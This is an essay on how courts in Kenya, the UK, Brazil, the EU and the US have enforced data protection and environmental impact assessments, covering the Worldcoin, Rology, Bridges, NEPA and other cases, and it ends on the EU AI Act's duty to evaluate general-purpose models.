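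Tools for Humanity paused Orb sign-ups but kept its app running, and called the directive's sixty-day delay disproportionate. On 14 September 2022, its lawyers told the office that it would go ahead and process sensitive data. Justice Roselyne Aburili, who decided the case in 2025, called this "utter defiance".

Whether the restriction still applied when the email was sent depends on the directive's exact wording. Aburili described the restriction as lasting until sixty days had passed or the company had provided a lawful basis, and the sixty days had run out about three weeks before the email. But an earlier High Court of Kenya ruling, *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024), quotes the directive as adding "whichever is later". Under that wording the restriction still applied, because the office had not accepted any lawful basis, and Aburili's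 description is fair.

The office then weakened its own position. On 15 September, the day after the email, it registered the German company as a data controller, and the American one the following April. In May 2023 it told both to stop collecting data, but that summer thousands of people went to a Nairobi conference centre to have their eyes scanned. The Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told MPs that her office had not known about this until it became public, according to Nation's *You've failed Kenyans, MPs tell Data Commissioner Immaculate Kassait over Worldcoin saga*.

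About 350,000 Kenyans signed up for Worldcoin, a quarter of its users worldwide. CIPIT says they all signed up within a week of the launch, but scanning had started two years earlier, so the total may include earlier sign-ups. The government suspended the project on 2 August 2023.

### From the suspension to the judgment

The Commissioner applied to the High Court a week later. On 14 August 2023 Justice Sifuna issued a conservatory order that barred the companies from collecting more data or "in any way dealing with" what they already had, until the court heard the application. In September the Commissioner cancelled both registrations and served an enforcement notice. The notice set terms for running the project properly rather than ending it. It told the companies to simplify their consent process, stop Orb operators from handling users' phones, and get explicit consent before sending sensitive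 data abroad.

Justice Kanyi Kimondo decided the application on 25 January 2024. The Commissioner had asked him to order the companies to preserve the data they had collected from Kenyans because investigations were continuing, and he did. He also blamed her office for registering the companies without "proper diligence" and called the later cancellation a "poor stratagem" to cover up negligence. He found that the data was out of her reach by then. Worldcoin Foundation, a Cayman Islands body never registered in Kenya, held the iris codes in the United States and the images in Italy or South Africa.

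Kimondo's order did not forbid new scans, and Sifuna's was to last only until the hearing. So from January 2024, the cancelled registrations seem to have been the main legal obstacle to resuming scans. In June 2024, after the public prosecutor closed the criminal case, Tools for Humanity announced that it would return to Kenya, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin's Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*.

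In a separate case, Katiba Institute and four other organisations applied for judicial review on 25 August 2023, and Aburili gave judgment 619 days later, on 5 May 2025. The case took almost twice as long as the Huduma card case, but the delay did less damage because the scanning had already stopped. Aburili followed the Huduma ruling on standing. The Commissioner supported Katiba Institute, after opposing it in the Huduma case.

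### Why public-law orders could bind private companies

Platinum De Plus, a Kenyan company that promoted Worldcoin, argued that courts can make judicial review orders only against public bodies. The Court of Appeal had described the orders that way in the 1997 case about cancelled examination results.

Aburili answered that Kenya's 2010 Constitution had changed the law. Under article 20, the Bill of Rights binds private persons and companies as well as the state. Article 23 lets the High Court enforce those rights with any appropriate remedy, including judicial review orders. The Fair Administrative Action Act also covers private persons whose actions affect someone's legal rights. She concluded that a court can make judicial review orders against a private body that performs a public function or has violated constitutional rights.

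That last condition is circular as a test of who can face judicial review, since a court cannot know whether a company has violated a right until it has decided the case. The precedent she cited also offers little support, because it concerned an appointment to the state's anti-corruption commission, and anything the Court of Appeal wrote about private parties went beyond that dispute.

The choice of remedy probably made no difference, though, because Article 23 also allows injunctions, and an injunction could have stopped the scanning too. But the claimants did need to show that the companies had violated a constitutional right. Privacy was the obvious one, because Worldcoin took biometric data directly from people's bodies. It would be harder to identify such a right if a product's dangers had nothing to do with personal data.

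### How the court reached companies abroad

The companies that owned Worldcoin were based in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. They objected that the claimants had not obtained the court's permission to serve legal papers outside Kenya.

Aburili replied that the claimants had served the papers inside Kenya, on the companies' agents. Kenyan procedure allows this if the agent does business there on the foreign company's behalf. The companies had also hired a law firm in Kenya, filed evidence and argued the merits before they raised the objection in their submissions at the end of the case. She held that they had given up the objection by taking part without protest.

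Neither reason would help against a company that operates only online, has no Kenyan agents and ignores the lawsuit. Worldcoin needed agents because somebody had to operate the Orb in person. Aburili seemed aware of this limit, since she said courts should not insist on old procedures for serving court papers abroad when email is faster and more reliable. But she also mentioned fairness and respect for other countries' courts as limits on any change.

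Enforcement is a further problem, because a Kenyan judge has no practical control over a server in Italy. The companies' strongest reason to obey was probably their wish to return to Kenya. Kassait was still worried about Kenya's control over data held by foreign companies as she prepared to leave office in November 2026. Asked whether the country had enough, she said "It's a yes and no" and blamed its dependence on foreign technology, according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

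### Whether the DPIA was missing, late or inadequate

On section 31, Tools for Humanity argued that it had submitted a DPIA in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023, and that the claimants had not identified anything wrong with it. Platinum De Plus argued that the Act did not require a DPIA. The Commissioner's lawyers said the companies had never produced an assessment that her office considered adequate.

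Aburili dealt with all of this in one sentence, saying that the evidence clearly showed a failure to conduct a DPIA as section 31 requires. She did not identify the evidence or explain what was wrong with the June 2022 report. Her orders refer to processing data "without undertaking (or using an inadequate)" DPIA, which leaves open whether there was no DPIA or an inadequate one.

The claimants' case was about the scanning of July 2023. For those scans, the finding makes sense only if the companies' report was inadequate, because the Commissioner had by then had it for about thirteen months, far longer than the sixty days in section 31. Some lawyers, including the law firm AB & David in its note *Privacy Compliance or Breach?*, have taken her to mean that no assessment existed before the scanning. That is a natural reading of the sentence, and it is true of the first scans, because the companies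 submitted their report more than a year after collection began.

That is probably what Aburili meant, since she wrote that the Commissioner's detailed account had persuaded her. But the Commissioner's objections, as the High Court of Kenya summarised them, were mostly about the project, not the assessment. A company with no lawful basis for its project can still produce an adequate assessment, one that describes the processing accurately and lists the risks. Because Aburili did not separate the adequacy of the assessment from the legality of the project, the next company can learn little from her judgment about what the assessment should have contained.

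She gave much more attention to consent, so the result did not depend on this point. She found that people had not consented freely, because the tokens lured "desperate and poor Kenyans", and that they had not understood the risks. A single consent form also covered several purposes, including training AI models on iris images.

Her reasoning about payment is open to dispute. Volunteers in drug trials are also paid, and few people would say that this alone makes their consent worthless. She also moved quickly from the possibility that people felt pressured to a finding that they had not chosen freely. The agents' conduct is better evidence that consent was lacking. Government investigators had found that some Worldcoin staff installed the app on people's phones and accepted the terms for them, so those people could not have given informed consent to the terms.

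### The orders and the condition for returning

Aburili prohibited the five companies from collecting, processing or transferring Kenyan biometric data from the Orb without an adequate DPIA, or with consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency. The three companies not registered in Kenya also had to register first. She quashed the original decision to collect the data and gave the companies seven days to erase what they had, under the Commissioner's supervision.

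This order was much more demanding than the one in the Huduma card case, where the ministry only had to complete an assessment. Even an excellent DPIA would not let Worldcoin resume giving out tokens for scans, which is how it had recruited users. The order is also clearer about quality, because it expressly rules out an inadequate assessment. It does not specify who decides whether a new one is adequate, but in practice the companies would have to satisfy the Commissioner to register again.

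The order applies only to data collected in Kenya, so it closed that market while the product kept growing elsewhere. Dina (2026) reported in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that Worldcoin's foundation, now called the World Foundation, raised $52 million in July 2026 to spread its digital identity to services including Zoom, Tinder and Docusign.

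### Deletion as a remedy

In the Huduma card case, the High Court left the state's database in place. Deletion was easier to order against Worldcoin, because Kenyans did not need its scans to collect a pension or get a passport. Deletion also dealt with data the companies had already taken, which a ban on future scanning could not do.

Aburili's May 2025 order to destroy the data was hard to reconcile with Kimondo's January 2024 order, which required the companies to preserve it and set no end date. Aburili did not mention the earlier order. The companies presumably treated the later order as replacing it, which makes sense if the investigations were over. But deletion also destroys evidence, making it harder for people to prove later what Worldcoin had taken from them.

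Checking the deletion took far longer than the seven days allowed for deleting the data. Later in May 2025, MPs asked for proof that World had erased the data, as it claimed, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan MPs want proof of biometric data deletion claim by World*. They had reason to be careful, because Tools for Humanity had given conflicting accounts in 2023. Its chief executive told MPs that the company deleted all images automatically after registration, as People Daily's *Worldcoin automatically deleted all data mined, CEO says* reported, but its chief legal officer wrote that September that Worldcoin Foundation was holding face and iris images abroad.

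The Commissioner's office confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, 260 days after the judgment. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the confirmation followed a compliance audit, but Dawan Africa's *Worldcoin confirms deletion of Kenyans biometric data after court ruling* describes independent public verification as limited. An audit can show that files are gone from the servers a company discloses, but it can hardly rule out a copy elsewhere.

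Aburili gave the Commissioner the job of supervising the deletion and closed the court's file, so the companies never had to return to court and account for what they had done. Kimondo had accused the Commissioner's office of negligence fifteen months earlier. Katiba Institute welcomed the outcome but wrongly credited the High Court with supervising the deletion.

The order also covered only the biometric data. Tools for Humanity had called the first phase of its project a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase", and its consent form mentioned training neural networks. If it trained any models on images of Kenyans' irises, it could delete every image and still keep the models. Aburili did not discuss this, and the claimants do not seem to have asked her to. It would be the main question in a case against an AI developer, because a trained model works just as well after its training data is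 deleted.

The companies apparently did not appeal. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans iris data after High Court ruling* described the deletion as the end of the legal battle. Capital Business reported that Worldcoin had expressed interest in returning to Kenya under a revised framework.

### The order against Rology

The High Court halted a second private company on 11 June 2026 (Dealfish, *Landmark High Court Ruling Halts Rology Medical Over Health Data Compliance*, 2026). The company was Rology Medical Kenya, the local affiliate of an Egyptian-founded business. Hospitals upload scans and patient histories to its platform, and radiologists in other countries interpret them. Four officials of the Kenya Association of Radiologists sued, alleging that Rology sent images abroad without patients' consent, did not disclose who had read them, and disclaimed responsibility for the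 accuracy of its reports. They also had a professional interest, since they argued that Rology put locally licensed radiologists at a disadvantage.

The petitioners described the platform as AI-assisted. Rology denied that AI produced its diagnoses, saying that its software matched images with radiologists and that licensed Kenyan specialists checked every report. Justice Patricia Nyaundi Mande did not need to settle this dispute to rule against the company, because her main ground was registration. "Registration is not a procedural nicety," she wrote, as quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Court freezes AI-powered radiology platform over patient safety, privacy fears*. The Kenya Medical Practitioners and Dentists Council, which regulates doctors, had not substantively answered the claim that Rology was operating without the required registration.

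The judge held that Rology's operations violated constitutional rights to health, consumer protection and fair labour practices, and that the regulator had exposed patients to an avoidable risk of privacy breaches. She also held that courts may intervene against digital or AI-driven health systems before any patient can prove an injury. This helps claimants who want a court to act early, but they must still identify a legal duty that the company has broken.

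Press accounts of the judgment do not list a missing DPIA among its grounds, but an assessment probably still matters to whether Rology can resume operations. *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures* (Gitonga, 2026) quotes the order, which suspends Rology "forthwith" until it has registered and complies with the Data Protection Act, the Digital Health Act and the regulations under them. Kenya's data protection regulations count large-scale processing of personal data as high-risk, and Rology said it had served more than 60,000 patients. If its processing counts as large-scale, complying with the Data Protection Act would include an assessment under section 31. The reported orders do not require anyone to test the platform's accuracy.

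Mande treated the number of patients as a reason to act. In the Maisha case, Justice Mugambi had let the programme continue because a million people were waiting for cards. The judges differed partly because Mugambi was deciding what should happen before trial, while Mande had already found violations. Rology said that it supported 40 public health facilities in a country short of radiologists, and press accounts mention no transition period for them. Some patients may have waited longer for a diagnosis as a result.

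The conditions for resuming are broad. Mande also ordered the health ministry and the medical council to cancel any approvals they had given Rology for handling patient records, so the company would need new ones. According to the press accounts, she did not say who would confirm that it had met the other conditions. One of the laws on her list, the Digital Health Act, may still be struck down. The High Court had earlier declared it unconstitutional, and it remains in force only because the Court of Appeal suspended that decision while it considers an appeal.

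## How judges decide whether an assessment is good enough

In the first Huduma Namba case, the Nubian Rights Forum and its allies argued that the system's design itself threatened privacy, partly because it stored everyone's details in one central database. In January 2020 Kenya's High Court said it had neither the jurisdiction nor the capability to prescribe a biometric system's architecture, according to *What Kenya needs to do to get it right on Huduma Namba* (Muya, 2021). The Forum appealed within three weeks. Its lawyer, Yussuf Bashir, faulted the judges for not finding the design flawed, according to *Huduma Namba war lands in Appeals Court* (Muthoni, 2020).

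The same judges had struck out the provisions on DNA and GPS coordinates, so they were willing to decide what data the state could collect, but not how it should store that data. Yet storage may affect the risk more, because a thief who breaks into a central database can take everyone's fingerprints, while stealing a card that stores its owner's fingerprints exposes only that person's.

A judge can check whether an assessment exists, whether it covers what the law lists, and whether its conclusions are sound. The first is usually easy to settle, and the second requires comparing the document with the statute. The third is much harder, because the judge may have to decide whether a database is secure or an algorithm accurate. It helps if judges say which of these questions they are deciding. Justice Aburili didn't do this in the Worldcoin case, where she condemned a disputed DPIA without saying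 what was wrong with it.

### The police DPIA in the Bridges case

The fullest judicial examination of a DPIA for a biometric system comes from Wales. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras captured the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. The system may have scanned 500,000 faces and immediately deleted the biometric data of anyone who did not match.

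Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued over two of these events. Section 64 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 requires police forces to write a DPIA on much the same terms as Article 35 of the GDPR. The force had written one, but Bridges argued that it was inadequate.

In 2019, two High Court judges held in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* that an organisation must actually comply with section 64, so a reasonable attempt is not enough. A DPIA fails if its writer starts from a "demonstrably false" footing or does the assessment in a way that is "clearly lacking". But if the writer has made a conscientious assessment, a court will "overstep the mark" by second-guessing it. The judges borrowed this approach from equality law, where courts check that officials have considered the essential questions and reached conclusions that are not irrational.

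In August 2020 three Court of Appeal judges reached the opposite result in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). They found that the force's rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. One category of people on the watchlists was "persons where intelligence is required". An interference with the right to private life must be "in accordance with the law", and this one was not because the rules left so much to individual officers.

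The DPIA therefore failed to comply with section 64, which required it to assess the risks created by the officers' discretion and set out measures against them. It did neither because it assumed that the force would respect the right to private life if it used the system as described.

The judges rejected the argument by Bridges's lawyers that the police had ignored people who were not on a watchlist, because the force had written that it intended to process "as many individuals as possible". The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, objected that the force had not addressed racial and gender bias or the consequences of false matches for innocent people. The judges noted that these points fell outside the ground of appeal, and did not say whether either omission would have been enough to make a DPIA inadequate.

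So the DPIA failed because of a legal error. Judges are well placed to find such errors, but the ruling gives little help to an organisation that gets the law right but does a thin risk analysis. Although the ruling also seems hard on the police, since two High Court judges had agreed with their view of the law, the practical risk was visible without a court. If officers can add anyone of interest to a watchlist, an assessor should ask what happens when they add too many people.

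### How the court handled the experts' dispute

Bridges had a separate claim under the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. His expert, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, said that facial recognition systems can make more mistakes with some groups if their training data is unbalanced. He could not say whether the Welsh system did, because he had no access to its training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier, replied that the data held roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but he would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive.

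The Court of Appeal refused to choose between the two experts because, it said, that was not its role in a judicial review. But the force lost because it had never tried to find out, directly or through independent tests, whether the software was unacceptably biased. The judges understood why a company would keep its training data secret, but held that the police could not rely on that secrecy to avoid their own duty.

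The force had some figures from a police officer, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were false. Of the false alerts, 98.5 percent concerned white people, about the same share as among the true alerts, and he concluded that he had seen no bias. Alerts for women were false 82 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for men, although many of the women's false alerts involved just two watchlist faces with very generic features.

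These figures were not enough to answer the question, because nobody knew who had walked past without setting off an alert. Suppose 9,900 white people and 100 Black people pass a camera, and the system wrongly flags 99 of the white people and one of the Black people. The error rate is 1 percent for both groups. If only ten of the 10,000 people were Black, the same alerts would give an error rate of 10 percent for Black people, about ten times the rate for white people. The force could not recover the missing numbers because it deleted unmatched faces to protect privacy. It needed a controlled test with volunteers whose characteristics were known.

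This is the most useful part of the judgment for anyone who wants courts to enforce technical assessments. The judges asked whether the body using the software had made reasonable enquiries about bias, which they could answer from witness statements without knowing whether the software was biased. They also rejected the defence that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, because people misidentify faces too. They thought a trial period made such enquiries more important.

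However, a duty to enquire does not set a limit on how much bias is acceptable. If the force had commissioned a test, found a modest disparity and carried on, the judges would have had to set that limit themselves or leave it to the police.

### What the police did next

The Court of Appeal made three declarations, one for each ground on which Bridges won, but did not order anyone to stop. The parties had agreed that no other remedy was needed. The court left each side to pay its own costs.

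The force paused its use of the cameras anyway. In March 2022, 19 months after the judgment, it announced new trial deployments in central Cardiff to check for bias (Jacques, 2022, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*). The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published its test results in April 2023, and the force then said it would resume regular use.

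The laboratory's finding depended on the system's settings. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported that the system can be set up in a way that creates no risk of discrimination. One of the settings is the similarity score at which the software reports a match, which users can change on most systems. A force that lowered the score to catch more suspects could no longer rely on the test.

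The declaration did not order South Wales Police to stop using the technology, but regular use then paused for more than two and a half years, and the declaration led to the independent test that had been missing. Kenya's stronger order in the Huduma card case produced an assessment that the ministry at first did not share. This comparison makes the declaration look somewhat more effective than it was. The pandemic had cancelled most large public events in 2020 and 2021, so the police probably lost little by pausing at first. A declaration also works only on a body that intends to obey the law, and South Wales Police had good reason to want a clean legal record because it was leading the national trials of the technology.

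### Impact reports in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court stopped a data transfer for which the government had promised an impact report. On 17 April 2020, early in the pandemic, the government issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. The measure covered more than 200 million people and required telephone companies to give the national statistics agency, IBGE, their customers' names, numbers and addresses for household surveys by phone.

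The Brazilian government's *Medida Provisória 954* (2020) required IBGE, the national statistics agency, to publish a data protection impact report. But it set no date for the report and did not require the data transfer to wait for it. Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure a week after it was issued and told IBGE not to request the data, according to Data Privacy Brasil's submission to the court (2020). The full court confirmed the suspension by ten votes to one on 7 May, according to Bioni and Monteiro's *A Landmark Ruling in Brazil*.

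The judges could not enforce a statutory duty to make the report first because Brazil's general data protection law, passed in 2018, was not yet in force, as Zanatta and Rielli noted in *Please do not share*. The judges relied on the Constitution instead. The government had not properly defined how IBGE would use the data or for what purpose, so nobody could judge whether the transfer was necessary. The Jamaican court reasoned similarly when it ruled against the state for not justifying itself. Publishing a report would not by itself have lifted the Brazilian suspension. The measure lapsed that August without becoming law.

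A more recent Brazilian case shows that an audit court might do the technical checking that judges avoid. The state of Paraná planned to auction Celepar, its public technology company, on 17 March 2026. Celepar stores tax records and other public data, according to NeoFeed. On 22 February Justice Flávio Dino suspended the sale, citing the state audit court's finding that the government had not done the minimum studies on the risks of giving up control of the company, as reported in Correio Braziliense's *Flávio Dino suspende privatização da Celepar* (2026).

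Eleven days later Paraná filed two impact reports with the national data protection agency (ANPD), one of them on police data. In *Nota Técnica nº 3/2026* (2026), the agency's staff asked for an up-to-date diagram of the databases. They also asked whether the police data sat in a separate database with its own credentials or only in a separate section of Celepar's system, and how data was copied between the company's own servers and the cloud. They wanted evidence that the separation existed or, failing that, a detailed plan for it.

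The staff also found that the existing arrangement was already unlawful before the sale, regardless of the commitments in the impact reports. Brazilian law lets a private-law company process the whole of a public security database only if the state owns all of the company's capital, and Celepar has other shareholders. The agency declined to give a final opinion in April because the legal position was still changing. The Supreme Court had begun voting on the case on 6 March, but Justice Cristiano Zanin asked for more time to study it.

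Dividing the work between judge and regulator makes sense, because only Dino could stop an auction, while the agency's monitoring staff could ask about database credentials, which few judges would think to do. The arrangement depends on the regulator having enough engineers and independence, but Kenya's Data Commissioner had been in office for only two days when the Huduma card launched.

### EU lawmakers and fingerprints on ID cards

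The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has considered whether lawmakers themselves must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A 2019 EU regulation required member states to put two fingerprints on the chip of every national identity card. A German citizen refused to give his, so the city of Wiesbaden denied him a card. The local administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether the regulation was valid, partly because the EU had adopted it without a DPIA.

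The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that no DPIA had been necessary. Article 35 of the GDPR applies to a controller that plans to process personal data. That includes the national authorities that take the fingerprints, but not the legislators who pass a law requiring them. This is a natural reading of the text, but it puts the assessment after the main decision. A passport office writing its DPIA can no longer reconsider whether the card should hold fingerprints.

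The judges did examine necessity and proportionality themselves. *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), records that the fingerprint requirement could affect 370 million of the 440 million people then living in the EU. The German court had pointed out that authorities detected only 38,870 fraudulent cards between 2013 and 2017, and that the number was falling. The Court of Justice still found the requirement compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection (Pingen, *ECJ Ruling on Fingerprints in Identity Cards*, 2024).

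The regulation was still invalid, because the EU had adopted it under the wrong treaty article and so by the wrong procedure. But the judges kept its effects in force until a replacement took over, for up to two years from the start of 2025, and member states kept taking fingerprints throughout. heise online's *Wiesbaden Administrative Court* reports that the German court eventually ruled that the card must include fingerprints, so the claimant had to give his despite his successful challenge to the regulation.

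### The American duty to assess environmental effects

American judges have enforced a duty to assess in environmental law for more than half a century. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect in January 1970. It requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a dam or a pipeline. The statement must describe the effects and compare the project with alternatives. If the agency is unsure whether the effects are significant, it can first write a shorter document called an environmental assessment.

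NEPA does not mention lawsuits, so challengers sue under a general statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a judge set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judicial review fills the same gap in Kenya. Challengers can use the 1946 statute only against federal agencies. A company building a factory with its own money and no federal permit has no duties under NEPA.

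The US Supreme Court has held that the duty is procedural. In *Robertson v Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington state that threatened a herd of mule deer. The judges wrote that NEPA forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected every deer in the herd to die, as long as it had properly studied the effects first.

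The court also ruled on disagreements between experts in *Marsh v Oregon Natural Resources Council*, decided the same day. The case concerned a dam that the Army Corps of Engineers had partly built. Opponents had two new documents suggesting that the dam would do more harm downstream than the Corps had predicted. The Corps had its own specialists review them and decided that it didn't need another impact statement. The judges accepted this, because an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts when specialists disagree.

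This rule is compatible with the Bridges judgment, although the Corps won its case and South Wales Police lost. The Corps had examined the contrary evidence and given reasons. The police had no expert of their own and obtained the supplier's statement only after Bridges sued. Judges in both countries defer to technical judgments but are much less patient when nobody has made one.

### When a missing statement stops a project

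For years, some American courts treated an injunction as the normal response to a breach of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The argument for this is that an assessment can hardly inform a project already under way.

*Winter v Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) made such orders harder to get. The US Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California using sonar that can injure whales and dolphins. It found no significant effect in a short environmental assessment and began the exercises without preparing a full environmental impact statement. A lower court restricted the sonar because of a "possibility" of irreparable harm to the animals.

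The Supreme Court said that someone who wants an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely without it, not merely possible. They must also show that they are likely to win, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. The majority lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had contested because it judged that realistic training mattered more than the harm to the animals, even if that harm was likely. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

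Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. The Navy had scheduled its full impact statement for after the exercises, which she thought defeated the Act's purpose of informing the public and decision-makers beforehand. The central difficulty with the test, as her objection shows, is that a claimant must prove likely harm to stop a project, but the missing study would often have shown whether harm was likely.

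The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to final orders in *Monsanto v Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Without preparing an impact statement, the Department of Agriculture had removed its restrictions on alfalfa genetically engineered to survive a weedkiller. Farmers who grew conventional alfalfa feared that the new variety would pollinate their crops. A lower court annulled the department's decision, ordered a statement, and banned almost all further planting of the engineered variety until the statement was ready.

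The Supreme Court overturned the ban. It held that a breach of NEPA creates no presumption in favour of an injunction, so the farmers had to meet the same test as any other claimant. But Monsanto had not appealed against the annulment of the decision, and the annulment alone kept the restrictions on the crop in place. The judges reasoned that if the annulment was enough to protect the farmers, a court did not need to add an injunction. Kenya's Justice Ngaah reasoned similarly when he quashed the Huduma card rollout and refused a separate order of prohibition.

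In practice, the result was close to a pause pending assessment. New planting stopped in 2007, and the department finished its impact statement in December 2010. In January 2011, after almost four years of delay, it again lifted the restrictions in full, as it had wanted to do from the start.

Annulment worked here because the crop needed the government's approval. If an activity needed no approval, a judge would have no decision to annul, so a claimant would need an injunction and would have to meet the stricter test.

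### Seven County and the turn to deference

The Supreme Court gave agencies still more protection in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after preparing an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the board had not said enough about the extra drilling the railway would encourage or about refining the oil elsewhere.

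All eight justices who took part sided with the board. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of an impact statement, and to accept their choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The board did not have to study other projects separate in time or place. The other three justices relied on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject the railway because of what others might do with the oil.

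Kavanaugh also wrote that even if a statement falls short, a court need not annul the approval unless it has reason to think a better statement might have led the agency to refuse. This limit on remedies may matter more than the deference. Judges had often annulled an approval because of a gap in the statement and sent the agency back to fill it. Now a challenger may also have to persuade the court that filling the gap could have changed the agency's decision.

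There is a good case for tolerating some omissions. A 3,600-page document will always have them, and an opponent with a skilled lawyer will find them. If courts could cancel a railway over any one of them, agencies would write ever longer statements that fewer people would read. The objection is that the agency both writes the statement and makes the decision, so it can nearly always say that one more chapter would have made no difference. A challenger will struggle to prove otherwise without that chapter.

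The claim that an assessment left something out is therefore weaker in American law than it was in Bridges, where a gap in the DPIA was enough for a declaration. Challengers still have a strong case when an agency prepares no statement for a project that plainly needs one, because the agency has made no choices about scope and detail for a judge to defer to.

### How often agencies lose, and how long it takes

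*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (Chiappa, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2024) examined 387 cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them. On average, the appeal ended 4.2 years after the agency published its environmental review. Campaign groups and other non-profit organisations brought 72 percent of the challenges.

The study comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a California research group that supports nuclear power and wants the government to approve energy projects faster. The institute takes the figures as evidence that lawsuits delay projects without improving many decisions. The count looks reliable, but that conclusion needs more support. The study covers only appeals, so it leaves out cases that ended in the trial court or in a settlement, where an agency with a weak case might well give in. The 4.2 years also include the time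 before anyone sued. And a lawsuit stops a project only if a judge orders a halt, although lenders may withhold money while the case is open.

Supporters of the Act prefer to count lawsuits as a share of all NEPA decisions. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that challengers took only about one in 450 NEPA decisions to court. But most of those decisions cover routine work, such as repairing a trail, and take little analysis. Bennon and Wilson (2023) found lawsuits against more than a quarter of 355 large energy and transport projects that needed a full impact statement, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

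Agencies won 80 percent of these appeals, but they still lost roughly 77 in ten years. Officials planning a pipeline will know this and write their next impact statement expecting that a judge may review it.

### Whether assessments change decisions

The alfalfa case suggests that assessments may not change decisions, since the department reached the same decision with an impact statement as without one. Reviews of the wider practice are only slightly more encouraging. More than 100 countries have copied the American model, but *Environmental impact assessment: Retrospect and prospect* (Jay and colleagues, 2007) found growing dissatisfaction with how little assessments influence whether governments approve projects. Governments approve projects with extra conditions much more often than they refuse them.

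The usual reply is that an assessment has most of its effect before any lawsuit, and often before anyone outside the agency sees a draft. An engineer who knows she must describe the damage to a wetland may route the road around it. Court files don't record that change, because nobody sues over a road that avoids the wetland. A sample of lawsuits therefore contains mostly projects that agencies refused to change, or changed too little to satisfy their opponents.

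*Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor's study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, found that the specialists these agencies hired to write environmental impact statements gained real influence over the design of projects. Their influence depended partly on outsiders being able to sue, because a manager who ignored the agency's own biologist might have to explain that decision to a judge. If that is right, the threat of a lawsuit could strongly affect many projects even if suits are rare and few succeed.

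Bradley Karkkainen described another early effect in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002). An agency can avoid the full statement if it reduces a project's expected harm below the level that counts as significant. Many agencies do this by adding safeguards to the plan, and then write only the short assessment. The safeguards help the environment, but the public gets a less detailed document, and often nobody checks later whether the safeguards worked.

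The reply is hard to test because almost any result in court fits it. A supporter could take a high win rate for agencies as evidence that their assessments have improved, or a low one as evidence that the threat of a lawsuit is real. A proper test would require comparing similar projects with and without a duty to assess, but researchers seldom find such pairs. Agencies may also respond to the threat of a lawsuit by adding pages to their assessments instead of changing their plans.

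There is even less evidence for DPIAs, because organisations rarely publish them and courts have examined so few. South Wales Police is one fairly clear example of a change. Before the judgment it relied on its supplier's assurances about bias, and afterwards it had independent test results and knew which settings to use. It continued to scan faces in the street, as one would expect when a duty to assess leaves the decision with the police.

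## Which laws require AI evaluations, and who can enforce them

The European Union and South Korea require developers of the most capable AI models to assess the risks those models pose. California requires large developers to publish how they assess these risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Katiba Institute sued over Kenya's missing data protection impact assessment, but none of these AI laws gives a campaign group an express right to sue over a missing test. A group would have to persuade a regulator to act or find another statute to sue under.

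### The European duty to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from very advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider, usually the developer, to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

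Article 55 sets no deadline for the evaluation. *Recital 114* comes closest, calling for evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but recitals only help judges interpret an EU law and create no duties themselves. A judge would therefore have to infer the deadline, whereas section 31 of Kenya's Act states it. The better argument is that the evaluation must come before the launch, because Article 55 covers risks that may stem from placing the model on the market, and a company can hardly prevent those afterwards. A provider could still argue that lawmakers left the deadline out on purpose.

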